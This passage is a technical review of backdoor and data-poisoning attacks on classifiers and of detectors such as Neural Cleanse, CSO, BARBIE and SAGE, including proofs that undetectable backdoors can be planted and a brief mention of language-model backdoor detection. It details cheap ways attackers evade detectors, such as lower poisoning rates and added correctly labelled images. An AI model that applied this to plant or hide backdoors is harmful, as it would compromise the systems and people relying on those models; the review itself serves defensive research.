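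The study's survey helps explain why the table of clean-label results has so many gaps. Over 73% of the papers surveyed evaluated their defences on digits or CIFAR-10, and most used visible, dirty-label triggers. Abad and colleagues describe clean-label attacks as largely overlooked, but they also list SIG among the five attacks that the papers test most often. If they mean the clean-label attack by Barni and colleagues, which they date to 2021, such attacks are less neglected than their description suggests.

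The study contradicts itself on adaptive attacks. Its introduction states that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, but its own count, repeated in the conclusion, shows that about 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is better evidence because it rests on a paper-by-paper review. "Consider" might include papers that discuss an adaptive attacker without mounting a serious attack, which would narrow the contradiction, but the study doesn't separate the two. Even at 58%, backdoor research lags behind research on adversarial examples, where Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly all new defences came with some adaptive test by 2020.

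Abad and colleagues left STRIP out of their experiments, although it is the second most common baseline in the papers they surveyed. STRIP's performance against Narcissus is one of the results still missing.

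## Have newer defences held up?

Newer defences catch many of the backdoors that Neural Cleanse, STRIP and Spectral Signatures miss. But most of the evidence comes from attacks older than the defence, and the few attacks aimed at a newer defence mostly came from its own inventors. Detection rates also fall sharply when the attacker poisons less data than the inventors did in their tests.

### A better search for the same trigger

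Neural Cleanse can miss a small trigger because its search gets stuck before finding it. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues traced this problem to the mask. Neural Cleanse turns a pixel $x$ into $(1-m)x + m\Delta$, where $m$ is the mask value and $\Delta$ is the pattern, so a small adjustment to $\Delta$ has an effect proportional to $m$. Where the mask is 0.05, the search gets only a twentieth of the signal about the pattern it would get at a mask of 1. The search tends to end with hundreds of faint changes, and the recovered trigger stops working well if the defender deletes them.

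Tao and colleagues drop the mask. For each pixel value, their search adjusts one number for brightening, $b_p$, and one for darkening, $b_n$:

$$x' = \text{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_p + 1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh b_n + 1\big)\Big)$$

The clip function keeps the result in the valid range. Since tanh levels off at −1, a pixel whose two numbers are both far below zero stays unchanged, even if those numbers shift slightly. The search can therefore converge on a solution that leaves most pixels unchanged, and a second term in the objective favours such solutions.

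Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse and their new search method to look for a trigger that makes a CIFAR-10 network without a backdoor classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse's trigger altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of images. The new method's trigger altered 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

Tao and colleagues then ran the new search on the four backdoored models published with WaNet. Neural Cleanse's anomaly index was between 1.03 and 1.74, below the threshold of 2. With the new search it was between 2.25 and 3.15, so the defence flagged all four. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned simple features such as curly lines. WaNet's extra training step had evidently hidden this cruder rule from Neural Cleanse without removing it. They report the same outcome for Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind backdoor and for Li and colleagues' invisible triggers.

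The new search keeps the same threshold and still assumes a small trigger, so an attacker with many target classes should still be able to spoil the comparison between classes. The blind backdoor is an adaptive attack, but it was trained against older searches, and a model trained against the new one would be a harder test. All three attacks use wrong labels, so they provide no direct evidence about clean-label attacks.

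### When the form of the trigger is unknown

Later inversion methods dropped the assumption that a trigger is a fixed change to certain pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) and its successor UNICORN (2023) train a small network to imitate whatever change the attacker makes to an image, and mask the latent representation to separate the backdoor's features from ordinary ones (as described in Yang, Miller and Kesidis, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, 2025). These methods instead need the backdoor to occupy its own part of the latent representation, which attacks such as Tan and Shokri's are designed to prevent.

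The UNICORN paper reported detecting 95% of patch backdoors when 5% of the training data was poisoned. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with only 0.1% poisoned, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. UNICORN then detected 54% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 48% of clean models, while Neural Cleanse detected 90% and wrongly flagged 28%. UNICORN did better than Neural Cleanse on less conventional triggers, detecting 56% of WaNet backdoors compared with 26%.

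The same experiments provide missing evidence on clean-label attacks. Neural Cleanse detected none of the label-consistent backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 42% on traffic signs, while UNICORN detected 74% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and deliberately chose low poisoning rates, so these figures are probably close to a worst case for non-adaptive attacks.

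*BAN* (2024) addresses a related problem. Newer defences that work in feature space depend too much on backdoor features being prominent, and they had done worse than older defences against attacks that change the input image. BAN perturbs the network's neurons with noise chosen to activate a hidden backdoor, and combines this with a mask on the features. The paper reports resistance to adaptive attacks, but acknowledges that the defender still needs clean images and that a fixed mask doesn't always line up with the boundary between ordinary and backdoor features.

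An attacker can also try to hide the backdoor in the network's weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) shows that earlier attacks leave neurons that a defender can separate from the ordinary ones. The paper's own attack, Grond, is much harder to remove. A pruning method that found a few backdoor neurons in earlier attacks could not find them in Grond, and fine-tuning changed Grond's weights less than those of a patch backdoor. These results are about repairing a model rather than detecting a backdoor, but BAN also relies on neurons to expose the backdoor, so Grond is a natural test for it. An attacker who wants inconspicuous weights probably has to control training.

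### Setting aside a class's ordinary features

In Neural Cleanse and many of its successors, a clean class with very distinctive features can score as high as the target class. Yang and colleagues' own defence, class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), deals with this by removing the contribution of each class's ordinary features before comparing the scores.

Suppose a simple linear classifier uses three features: wheels, feathers and a stamp. Its weights are (5, 0, 0) for "truck" and (0, 3, 2) for "bird", where the 2 comes from a backdoor. A detector that looks for the highest score any input of length 1 can reach gets 5 for trucks and $\sqrt{3^2+2^2} \approx 3.6$ for birds, so it suspects the wrong class. If the detector may only use inputs that share nothing with the class's clean images, the truck score falls to 0 and the bird score to 2. Only the backdoor is left. In general, with $w_k$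 for the weights of class $k$, the score is

$$l_k = \max_{y}\; w_k^{\top} y \qquad \text{subject to } \|y\| = 1 \text{ and } y \perp \text{every clean image of class } k$$

If the weights of each clean class are a combination of its training images, its score is exactly zero.

Deep networks aren't linear, so for them CSO uses a penalty. The defender first learns a mask $v_t$ that picks out the parts of the latent representation that the network needs to recognise class $t$. The penalty for a candidate input $z$ is its average similarity to clean images of that class:

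$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} \max\big(0,\; \cos(S(z),\; v_t \odot S(x))\big)$$

Here $S$ gives the latent representation, $D_t$ is a small set of clean images of class $t$, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The defender can add this penalty to several existing detectors. It worked best with MMBD, a detector that searches for an input on which one class outscores all others by the widest possible margin.

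The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 models in which each version found the backdoor and identified the correct target class. The attacks in the table make the model assign every triggered image to one class.

| Attack | Labels | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 0.1% poisoned | Dirty | 82% | 92% |
| Input-aware | Dirty | 76% | 84% |
| Tan and Shokri | Dirty | 0% | 40% |
| Label-consistent, 5% poisoned | Clean | 30% | 76% |
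| Refool (triggers that look like reflections) | Clean | 76% | 94% |
| Narcissus | Clean | 16% | 56% |
| SIG | Clean | 100% | 100% |

CSO also reduced the share of clean models wrongly flagged from 14% to 4%. The defender needed only ten clean images per class, and five worked nearly as well.

Narcissus is the hardest of the clean-label attacks for CSO, probably because its trigger consists of features of the target class. CSO steers the search away from those features, and so possibly away from the trigger too. The SIG pattern is unrelated to the target class, and even plain MMBD always finds it.

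Yang and colleagues report that detection of the label-consistent attack rose to 100% when they poisoned 10% of the data. If that 10% refers to the whole training set, as in their other tests, they poisoned every image in the target class. Turner and colleagues found that this reveals the attack even without a detector.

Yang and colleagues tested MMBD with CSO against two attacks that they treated as adaptive. It detected 98% of Adap-Blend models. The other attack used a patch from a picture of a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class, so that the trigger would resemble the class's ordinary features. Detection fell only from 100% to 90% as they made the patch more visible. This is a fairly mild test. The similarity between triggered images and real dogs never exceeded 0.64, compared with about 0.67 between real dogs, and the attack did not train the network to close that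 gap. Tan and Shokri's attack does train the network to close it, and CSO missed 60% of those backdoors. That figure comes from only ten models, so the true rate is uncertain.

Yang and colleagues' own mixed-label attack, which only requires changing the training data, also made CSO less effective. It closely resembles Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack, which also adds correctly labelled triggered images from outside the source class, although Yang and colleagues call it novel. With a patch trigger and one source class, detection fell from 96% to 70% when they added 50 correctly labelled images to 50 mislabelled ones, and to 46% when they added 150. Detection was 36% with a VGG-16 network and 20% with a vision transformer.

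### Which representation wins?

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *BARBIE*, argue that distance is the wrong way to measure latent separation, because an attacker can train the distance away. They instead mix two latent representations and see which one determines the answer. Let $v_b$ come from class $b$ and $v_k$ from class $k$, and let $f_c$ be the rest of the network. The relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the answer to $k$:

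$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k} = \min \beta \quad \text{such that } f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k$$

Suppose $v_b$ gives class $b$ a score of 6, $v_k$ gives class $k$ a score of 2, and mixing them with weights $1-\beta$ and $\beta$ scales their scores by the same weights. The network's prediction switches from $b$ to $k$ when $2\beta$ exceeds $6(1-\beta)$, which happens above $\beta = 0.75$. If a trigger raised the score for $b$ to 18, the threshold would rise to $\beta = 0.9$.

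In trial models with "class 0" as the target, the average score for that class was 0.65 with an ordinary patch, 0.35 with Adap-Patch and 0.17 with the input-aware attack, compared with averages of around 0.5 in a clean model. BARBIE checks for deviations in both directions, because ordinary triggers dominate too much and triggers that work only with certain images dominate too little. Weakening the backdoor is therefore not enough to escape it.

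The defender needs clean models to learn which scores are normal, but no images, because BARBIE constructs its latent representations by optimisation. Zhang and colleagues used 60 clean models per dataset (30% of their 200) and adjusted the method's settings for each dataset. A platform that hosts many models might have 60 clean ones, but a person who downloads one model won't.

On four small datasets, BARBIE detected at least 99.6% of Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend models and between 96.8% and 100% of Narcissus models. It wrongly flagged at most 3.65% of clean models. It did worst on source-specific attacks, where it detected as few as 84% of models. In all these tests, the attacker controlled training.

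Zhang and colleagues also designed two adaptive attacks. One trains the network to give triggered images latent representations similar to clean ones, and the other makes triggered images as different from each other as possible. BARBIE detected at least 99.69% of the resulting models. But both attacks change the distances between representations, which BARBIE was designed not to rely on, and neither adds the competition score to the training objective. The Live Trojan attack on STRIP penalised the quantity that the defender measures. An equally direct attack on BARBIE would train the network to keep its competition scores in the normal range, and the results don't show whether BARBIE would detect such a network.

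The comparisons with older defences also need caution. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse found only 8.2% of ordinary patch backdoors on CIFAR-10. It found 90% in Yang and colleagues' tests, which used very little poisoned data, and all of them in Wang and colleagues' tests. The gap suggests a problem with how Zhang and colleagues set up the search. On CIFAR-100, BARBIE detected 90.3% of patch backdoors and STRIP 99.1%, so the newer method isn't always better.

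### Checking inputs as they arrive

Zhang and colleagues report STRIP's performance against Narcissus, which Abad and colleagues do not. They adapted STRIP to test whole models, using a threshold based on known clean and backdoored ones. It identified 93.3% of Narcissus models on CIFAR-10 and 32.5% on handwritten digits, but none on traffic signs or on a ten-class set of larger photographs. A clean-label trigger spread over the whole image therefore escapes STRIP often, but not always. These rates apply to models and don't show how many triggered inputs STRIP would miss.

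There is also some doubt about where Narcissus works. Zhang and colleagues could not get it to work on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 network. In Abad and colleagues' tests of other networks, CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which it had worked.

Like STRIP, SCALE-UP (2023) disturbs the input, but it multiplies all the pixel values by 2, 3 and so on instead of blending in a second image. It then checks whether the predicted class stays the same, assuming that a backdoored prediction survives scaling better than an ordinary one. The check needs only the predicted class, so it doesn't depend directly on the entropy of the model's output. Dropping the blending also means that no second image covers a faint trigger.

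Scaling can still destroy a trigger. If a trigger raises a pixel from 200 to 210, doubling pushes both values past the maximum of 255, and the difference disappears. An attacker who controls training could also teach the model to classify brightened triggered images correctly, much as Gao and colleagues trained a model to respond differently to triggered images under an overlay.

Another kind of detector, TED, follows an input's latent representation through every layer of the network and ranks how close it is to clean examples at each layer. *TED++* (2025) reports that this ranking fails against Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend and an older trojan attack. According to the paper, poisoned inputs drift away from the surface on which a class's clean representations lie, then come back close to it, and simple distances miss this movement. TED++ therefore builds a thin tube around that surface and ranks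 inputs by their position relative to the tube. It still assumes that triggered inputs leave the region of clean ones in some layer.

### Starting from known examples

Some training-data filters look for separation between poisoned and clean examples outside the late-layer representation. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* measures how each training example influences the network's parameters. The silhouette score, which rises as two groups become more distinct, was on average 122% higher by this measure than in the usual representations. Qi and colleagues measured silhouette scores of 0.11 for Adap-Blend and at least 0.26 for the ordinary attacks. If the average gain applied to Adap-Blend, its score would rise to about 0.24, almost as high as for an ordinary attack.

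A defender can also start from verified examples instead of looking for unusual images, but such examples are hard to find. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from the work on Meta-Sift, a 2023 method. When 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks, they missed over 86% of the poisoned images whose pixels had changed but whose labels were correct. Several defences that rely on a trusted set also failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

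Meta-Sift selects a small clean subset from the poisoned data itself, which can then serve as the trusted set for another defence. Han and colleagues instead used its ranking to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. In attacks without a trigger, this removed at most 105 of 500 poisoned images. The test provides little evidence about Meta-Sift's intended use, since a method can be good at finding 1,000 clean images without being good at finding the poisoned ones.

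SAGE starts from a few examples of both kinds. In the main tests the defender has 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset turns every image into a feature vector. The estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is then a weighted average over the verified set $G$:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

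where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $j$, $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the nearest examples count. SAGE removes an image when $\hat g_i$ reaches 0.5.

An image equally similar to all 22 examples gets $2/22 \approx 0.09$ and stays. If an image is equally similar to both poisoned examples, and equally similar to all the clean ones, SAGE removes it once its similarity to the poisoned examples exceeds its similarity to the clean ones by $\ln(10)/\tau$. Han and colleagues list two values of $\tau$ for what appears to be the same configuration, 13.0 and 3.5. The required difference is 0.18 with the first and 0.66 with the second, so the choice of $\tau$ would greatly affect which images SAGE removes.

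The method was tested on Narcissus and on Nguyen and colleagues' attacks on unusual images, with 10% of one CIFAR-10 class poisoned. The table shows attack success rates after filtering and retraining. FLARE is a 2025 filter that combines information from all the network's layers.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% | 12.4% | 4.5% |
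| Patch on unusual images | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% | 89.6% | 7.0% |
| Faint picture on unusual images | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% | 56.1% | 10.2% |
| SIG on unusual images | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% | 76.1% | 7.2% |

FLARE stopped the attacks best but reduced clean accuracy to between 46% and 55%, which would make the classifier useless. SAGE kept accuracy near 93% or above. It was clearly better than the two older filters against the attacks on unusual images, but the backdoor still worked on 27% to 46% of triggered images. The older filters did well against Narcissus with 500 poisoned images in this test, but that doesn't show that they would find the 25 that Zeng and colleagues used.

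SAGE also depends on someone finding two poisoned images. Suppose inspectors recognise 14% of the poisoned images they see, in line with the Meta-Sift finding. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, they would have to look at about 1,400 random images to confirm two, and if only 25 are poisoned, more than 28,000. Careful forensic work might recognise more of the poison, but it takes more time per image.

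Han and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks. They point out that the attacker doesn't know which examples the defender will verify, and say that making the poisoned images differ from each other is a more promising way to evade SAGE. Adap-Patch already does this by varying its triggers, though it mislabels some images.

### Triggers made of words

The idea of trigger inversion carries over to language models. The defender searches for a short input that produces the attacker's chosen behaviour in many different contexts. This search is harder than it is for images because an optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make one word slightly more like another. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) study detectors that decide whether a released model has a backdoor. These detectors do well on standard benchmarks, and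 the researchers test whether they still do well when the method of planting the backdoor varies. This is a useful test of robustness, but it differs from optimising a backdoor against a particular detector, and detecting a backdoor is also different from recovering its trigger.

### What each reply costs the attacker

Defences proposed since 2022 vary in how far they depart from earlier methods. Tao and colleagues improved Neural Cleanse's trigger search but kept its assumptions. CSO makes the target class stand out more, but it still compares classes and needs the backdoor to differ from that class's own features. UNICORN, BARBIE and SAGE made larger changes. UNICORN does not assume a fixed form for the trigger, BARBIE replaces distance with dominance, and SAGE uses known examples instead of searching for outliers.

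Few attackers have needed a new idea to respond to these changes. Some of the most effective responses take little effort, such as poisoning less of the training data.

| Attacker's choice | Effect on the defence | Attack success | Further cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with 0.1% poison instead of 5% | UNICORN's detection: 95% to 54% | 99.9% at the lower rate | None |
| 50 correctly labelled images added to a patch attack | CSO's detection: 96% to 70% | 92.2% to 92.1% | Clean accuracy falls by 1 point |
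| 150 such images added | CSO's detection: 96% to 46% | 92.2% to 88.9% | Four times as many poisoned images |
| Adap-Blend instead of an ordinary blended image | SPECTRE's removal of poison: 96.4% to 6.9% | 89.0% to 76.5% | Correctly labelled triggered images |
| Tan and Shokri's training penalty | MMBD detects 0%, or 40% with CSO | – | Control of training |

The first row combines results from two research groups, so part of the drop may come from differences between their tests. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern with another detector, whose detection of patch backdoors fell from a reported 100% at a 5% poisoning rate to 72% at 0.1%.

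In the mixed-label attack, adding correctly labelled images reduced the patch's success rate from 98.6% to 85.2% on a 40-class set of small photographs, a much larger drop than on CIFAR-10. A clean-label attacker, who keeps all the labels correct, has to accept success rates that vary greatly between datasets and training runs to get Narcissus's low poisoning rate.

Defenders' gains have also come with greater requirements. Neural Cleanse needs one model and some clean images, whereas BARBIE needs dozens of clean models and SAGE needs confirmed examples of the attack it is meant to stop. The evidence for the defences is also newer than the evidence for the attacks, and the adaptive tests of CSO and BARBIE were run by their own developers.

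## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

There are limits, but no known limit shows that backdoors planted with ordinary poisoned data are undetectable. A detector has to assume something about clean data or the attack, because a trigger can look exactly like a natural feature. In some kinds of model, an attacker who controls training can also plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Some researchers therefore try to remove backdoors without first detecting them, or to limit the effect a given number of poisoned samples can have.

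### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Suppose a training set has 300 photographs of cats wearing hats, and no other animal in it wears one. A network trained on these images will probably predict "cat" more often when an image contains a hat. An attacker may have pasted the hats in, or the photographs may come from a website where people dress up their cats. If the files are identical in both cases, a detector that examines only the files must return the same result for both, and it will be wrong in one of them. Examining the trained network doesn't help, because the same data produce the same kind of network.

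In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues carried out this attack by pasting computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet. They kept the labels, which makes it a clean-label attack. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". They also found a trigger that requires no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that networks trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most kinds of planted backdoor.

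The argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions about clean data. Spectral Signatures borrows from robust statistics, whose outlier-detection methods assume that clean data follow a known type of distribution. Nobody knows what type of distribution photographs follow. Some triggers are still easy to find. Anyone who knows what photographs look like would suspect 500 pictures with the same black-and-white square in the corner. But that suspicion also relies on an assumption about clean data, and an attacker can get around it with a trigger that could plausibly occur by chance.

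### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption tied to the attack's success, namely that the trigger affects the network more than any natural feature found in the same number of images. To measure a feature $\phi$, they train networks on random subsets $S'$ of the training set and compute

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; k \text{ images in } S' \text{ have } \phi,\; z \notin S'\big], \qquad s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

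Here $z$ is a random training image with the feature, and $f(z;S')$ is the margin in favor of $z$'s label when a network trained on $S'$ classifies $z$. The strength $s_\phi(k)$ is the gain in that margin from one more image with the feature. The assumption is that the trigger's strength at $k = \alpha p$ exceeds that of every other feature present in $p$ images by some $\delta$, where $p$ is the number of images with the trigger and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the data in each subset.

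Using the detector doesn't require knowing what the trigger looks like. It approximates $f(z;S')$ by a sum of weights, one for each training image in $S'$. A feature's strength is roughly the average weight that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that other images have on them. If a stamped image adds 0.020 to the margin on another stamped image and an unstamped one adds 0.001, the stamp has a strength of 0.019. The detector searches for the group of images with the greatest strength. If the assumption holds by a wide enough margin and the weights are accurate, that group is exactly the poisoned images. An exact search takes too long, so Khaddaj and colleagues use an approximate one and usually discard the 10% of images that it selects most often.

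The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against eight versions of the attacks by Gu and colleagues and by Turner and colleagues. For four of these tests, the table gives the share of triggered test images that the retrained network classified correctly.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Strongest-feature detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label patch | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
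| Dirty-label patch | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, images altered | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, images only stamped | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight tests. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because estimating the weights required training 100,000 networks for each poisoned dataset.

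The assumption failed at first for the dirty-label attack with 5% poison. Each network trained on a random half of the data, which contained about 1,250 poisoned images. That was more than enough to learn the trigger, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Using 30% of the data for each network fixed this. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images were poisoned, but a real defender wouldn't know that. The failure also exposes a gap in their justification. A successful attack means that the margin rises somewhere between no poisoned images and $p$ of them, but not necessarily at $\alpha p$, where the detector measures it.

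Clean labels further weaken the case for the assumption, because the detector measures strength on the poisoned training images. The network already recognises a correctly labelled bird, so the stamp can add little to that image's margin, even if it later works on trucks. The assumption still held in all four clean-label tests, but it is more doubtful for a trigger like the one in Narcissus, which imitates the target class and needs only 25 images. Many natural groups of 25 similar photographs might influence one another more strongly than the poisoned images do.

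Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better trigger, so there is no basis for a detector to flag the attacker's trigger instead. This is consistent, but it doesn't help the defender much. An attacker only needs a trigger that works often enough, and a defender who removes the hats or tennis balls instead still has the backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

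*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays an outside company to train a two-class classifier. The company returns a model and keeps a secret key, which lets it flip the model's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no test that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. The proofs that such backdoors can be built rest on the same kind of unproven but widely trusted assumptions as modern encryption.

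For testers who can only query the model, the result applies to every kind of classifier. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The backdoor responds to a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of the key can produce. Without the key, a tester has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Reading the model's code doesn't make such an input easier to find, although a tester might recognise the signature check and realise that something is wrong.

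Hiding the backdoor from someone who can see the weights is harder, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two families of networks with one hidden layer. One of them, called Random Fourier Features, classifies an input $x$ by

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$, while $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random. The attacker trains honestly on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't detect the tampering unless they can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. The other family uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and relies on a different hardness assumption.

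In the Fourier construction, the attacker adds the same small change to every input, so the model has a small, reusable trigger much like the ones Neural Cleanse looks for. But a fast search that reliably found this trigger would also solve the lattice problem. A trigger can therefore satisfy a detector's assumptions and still be too hard to find.

The theorems don't cover data-only attacks, whether clean-label or dirty-label, because they apply to an attacker who controls at least the random numbers used in training. The construction that withstands inspection of the weights uses no poisoned samples. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning probably can't achieve this kind of undetectability, and cite Spectral Signatures as the reason. Qi and colleagues later got poisoned data past that filter, but evading the known filters is a much weaker result than evading every efficient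 test.

The result also doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way, where many rounds of training change the initial random weights. It also assumes that the tester has not seen a triggered input. STRIP receives one whenever the attacker uses the backdoor, so the theorem doesn't rule out detection at that point.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but ordinary gradient training doesn't change its weights. They don't show that the rewrite would go undetected by someone inspecting those weights.

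### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes avoid a backdoor by never running the model on the suspicious input. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, and the model is accurate on most inputs but may be wrong on $x^*$. The defender picks a random direction and runs the model on the points at distances 1 and 2 from $x^*$ in that direction. If the outputs are 5 and 7, extrapolating gives 3 at $x^*$, regardless of what the attacker planted there. Repeating this in other directions and taking the median protects against occasional errors at the sampled points.

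Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a guarantee in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. For every input, including one chosen by the attacker, the repaired answer almost certainly lies within a set distance of a reference answer that doesn't depend on the supplied model. For nearly linear functions, the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input dimensions $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch would take at least on the order of $n$ examples.

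The method pays for this by magnifying small errors. In many dimensions, random points tend to lie far from $x^*$ and at similar distances from it. If the distances are 0.98 and 1.00 and each answer is off by 0.01, the error at $x^*$ can reach

$$0.01 \times \frac{1.00 + 0.98}{1.00 - 0.98} = 0.99$$

In general, the error grows in proportion to $n$. For a polynomial of degree $d$, the bound on this growth is $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring constants, which is 16 million when $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 2$.

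Goldwasser and colleagues can also produce a whole clean model when the correct labels are close to a function, such as a shallow decision tree, that is made of a few strong periodic components. They use the suspect model only to identify those components, then measure their sizes on clean data.

All these guarantees require the defender to know what kind of function produces the correct labels, and they assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known region. As far as anyone knows, photographs meet neither condition. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable, because for arbitrary data, access to the suspect model doesn't make it substantially easier to learn a clean one. The repair works against an attacker who trains the model, but it assumes this attacker can't influence the true labels or any clean data the defender uses.

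### Detection as a game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who sees both the model and one input, and has to decide whether that input triggers a backdoor. In their game, the attacker picks a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and an honest function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$. Chance then draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function $f^*$ from the same class such that

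$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\big] \le \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$$

The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The trigger has to be random, because an attacker who could choose it could make the two cases look the same.

With unlimited computing time, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is $1 - \Theta(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F}))$, or one half if that is larger. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". To reach this confidence, the defender repeatedly learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect model's outputs, and raises the alarm if most of these functions label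 the input differently from the suspect model.

With a VC dimension of 10 and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the defender can use samples of about 2,000 inputs. Each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no input with an altered answer, and the chance of a wrong verdict is provably at most about 1.5%. With a VC dimension of one million, the same proof guarantees a chance under 10% only if $\varepsilon$ is below about one in 150 million.

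What a defence can achieve also depends on computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. It is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions exist and programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that two programs with the same behaviour look alike.

Small decision trees are an encouraging case because detecting a trigger can be faster than learning the tree. When inputs are evenly distributed, the defender only has to count the tests an input goes through before it reaches an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, an ordinary input has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of going through 30 or more tests. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, its trigger must follow such a rare path in either the original tree or the altered one. A randomly chosen trigger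 is unlikely to follow one in the original, so the long path is probably in the altered tree, where the defender can detect it.

The game allows any change to the model, so it doesn't depend on labels. But its trigger is an ordinary input chosen at random, whereas a photograph with a stamp in the corner is not typical of ordinary photographs. The results therefore don't directly describe the image attacks that STRIP is meant to detect.

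### Limiting what poisoned samples can do

A certified defence guarantees that a prediction stays the same as long as the attacker changes no more than a stated number of training examples. The guarantee covers every change within that limit, including those made by adaptive and clean-label attacks. An early paper, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), bounded only the average loss after a defender removes outliers, using approximations that rely on assumptions about the clean data.

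Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training set into $k$ separate parts, train one network on each, and let the networks vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part by its own content, so adding or deleting an image affects only one network. If $n_c$ networks vote for the winning class $c$, the number of additions and deletions that can't change the result is

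$$\bar\rho(x) = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ accounts for ties, which go to the lower-numbered class. Suppose 120 networks vote "bird" and 85 vote "truck", the runner-up, with "bird" winning ties. Adding or deleting one image can move one vote from "bird" to "truck", reducing the 35-vote lead by two, so the prediction is safe against up to 17 such changes. Altering an existing image counts as a deletion and an addition, so the prediction is guaranteed against only eight altered images.

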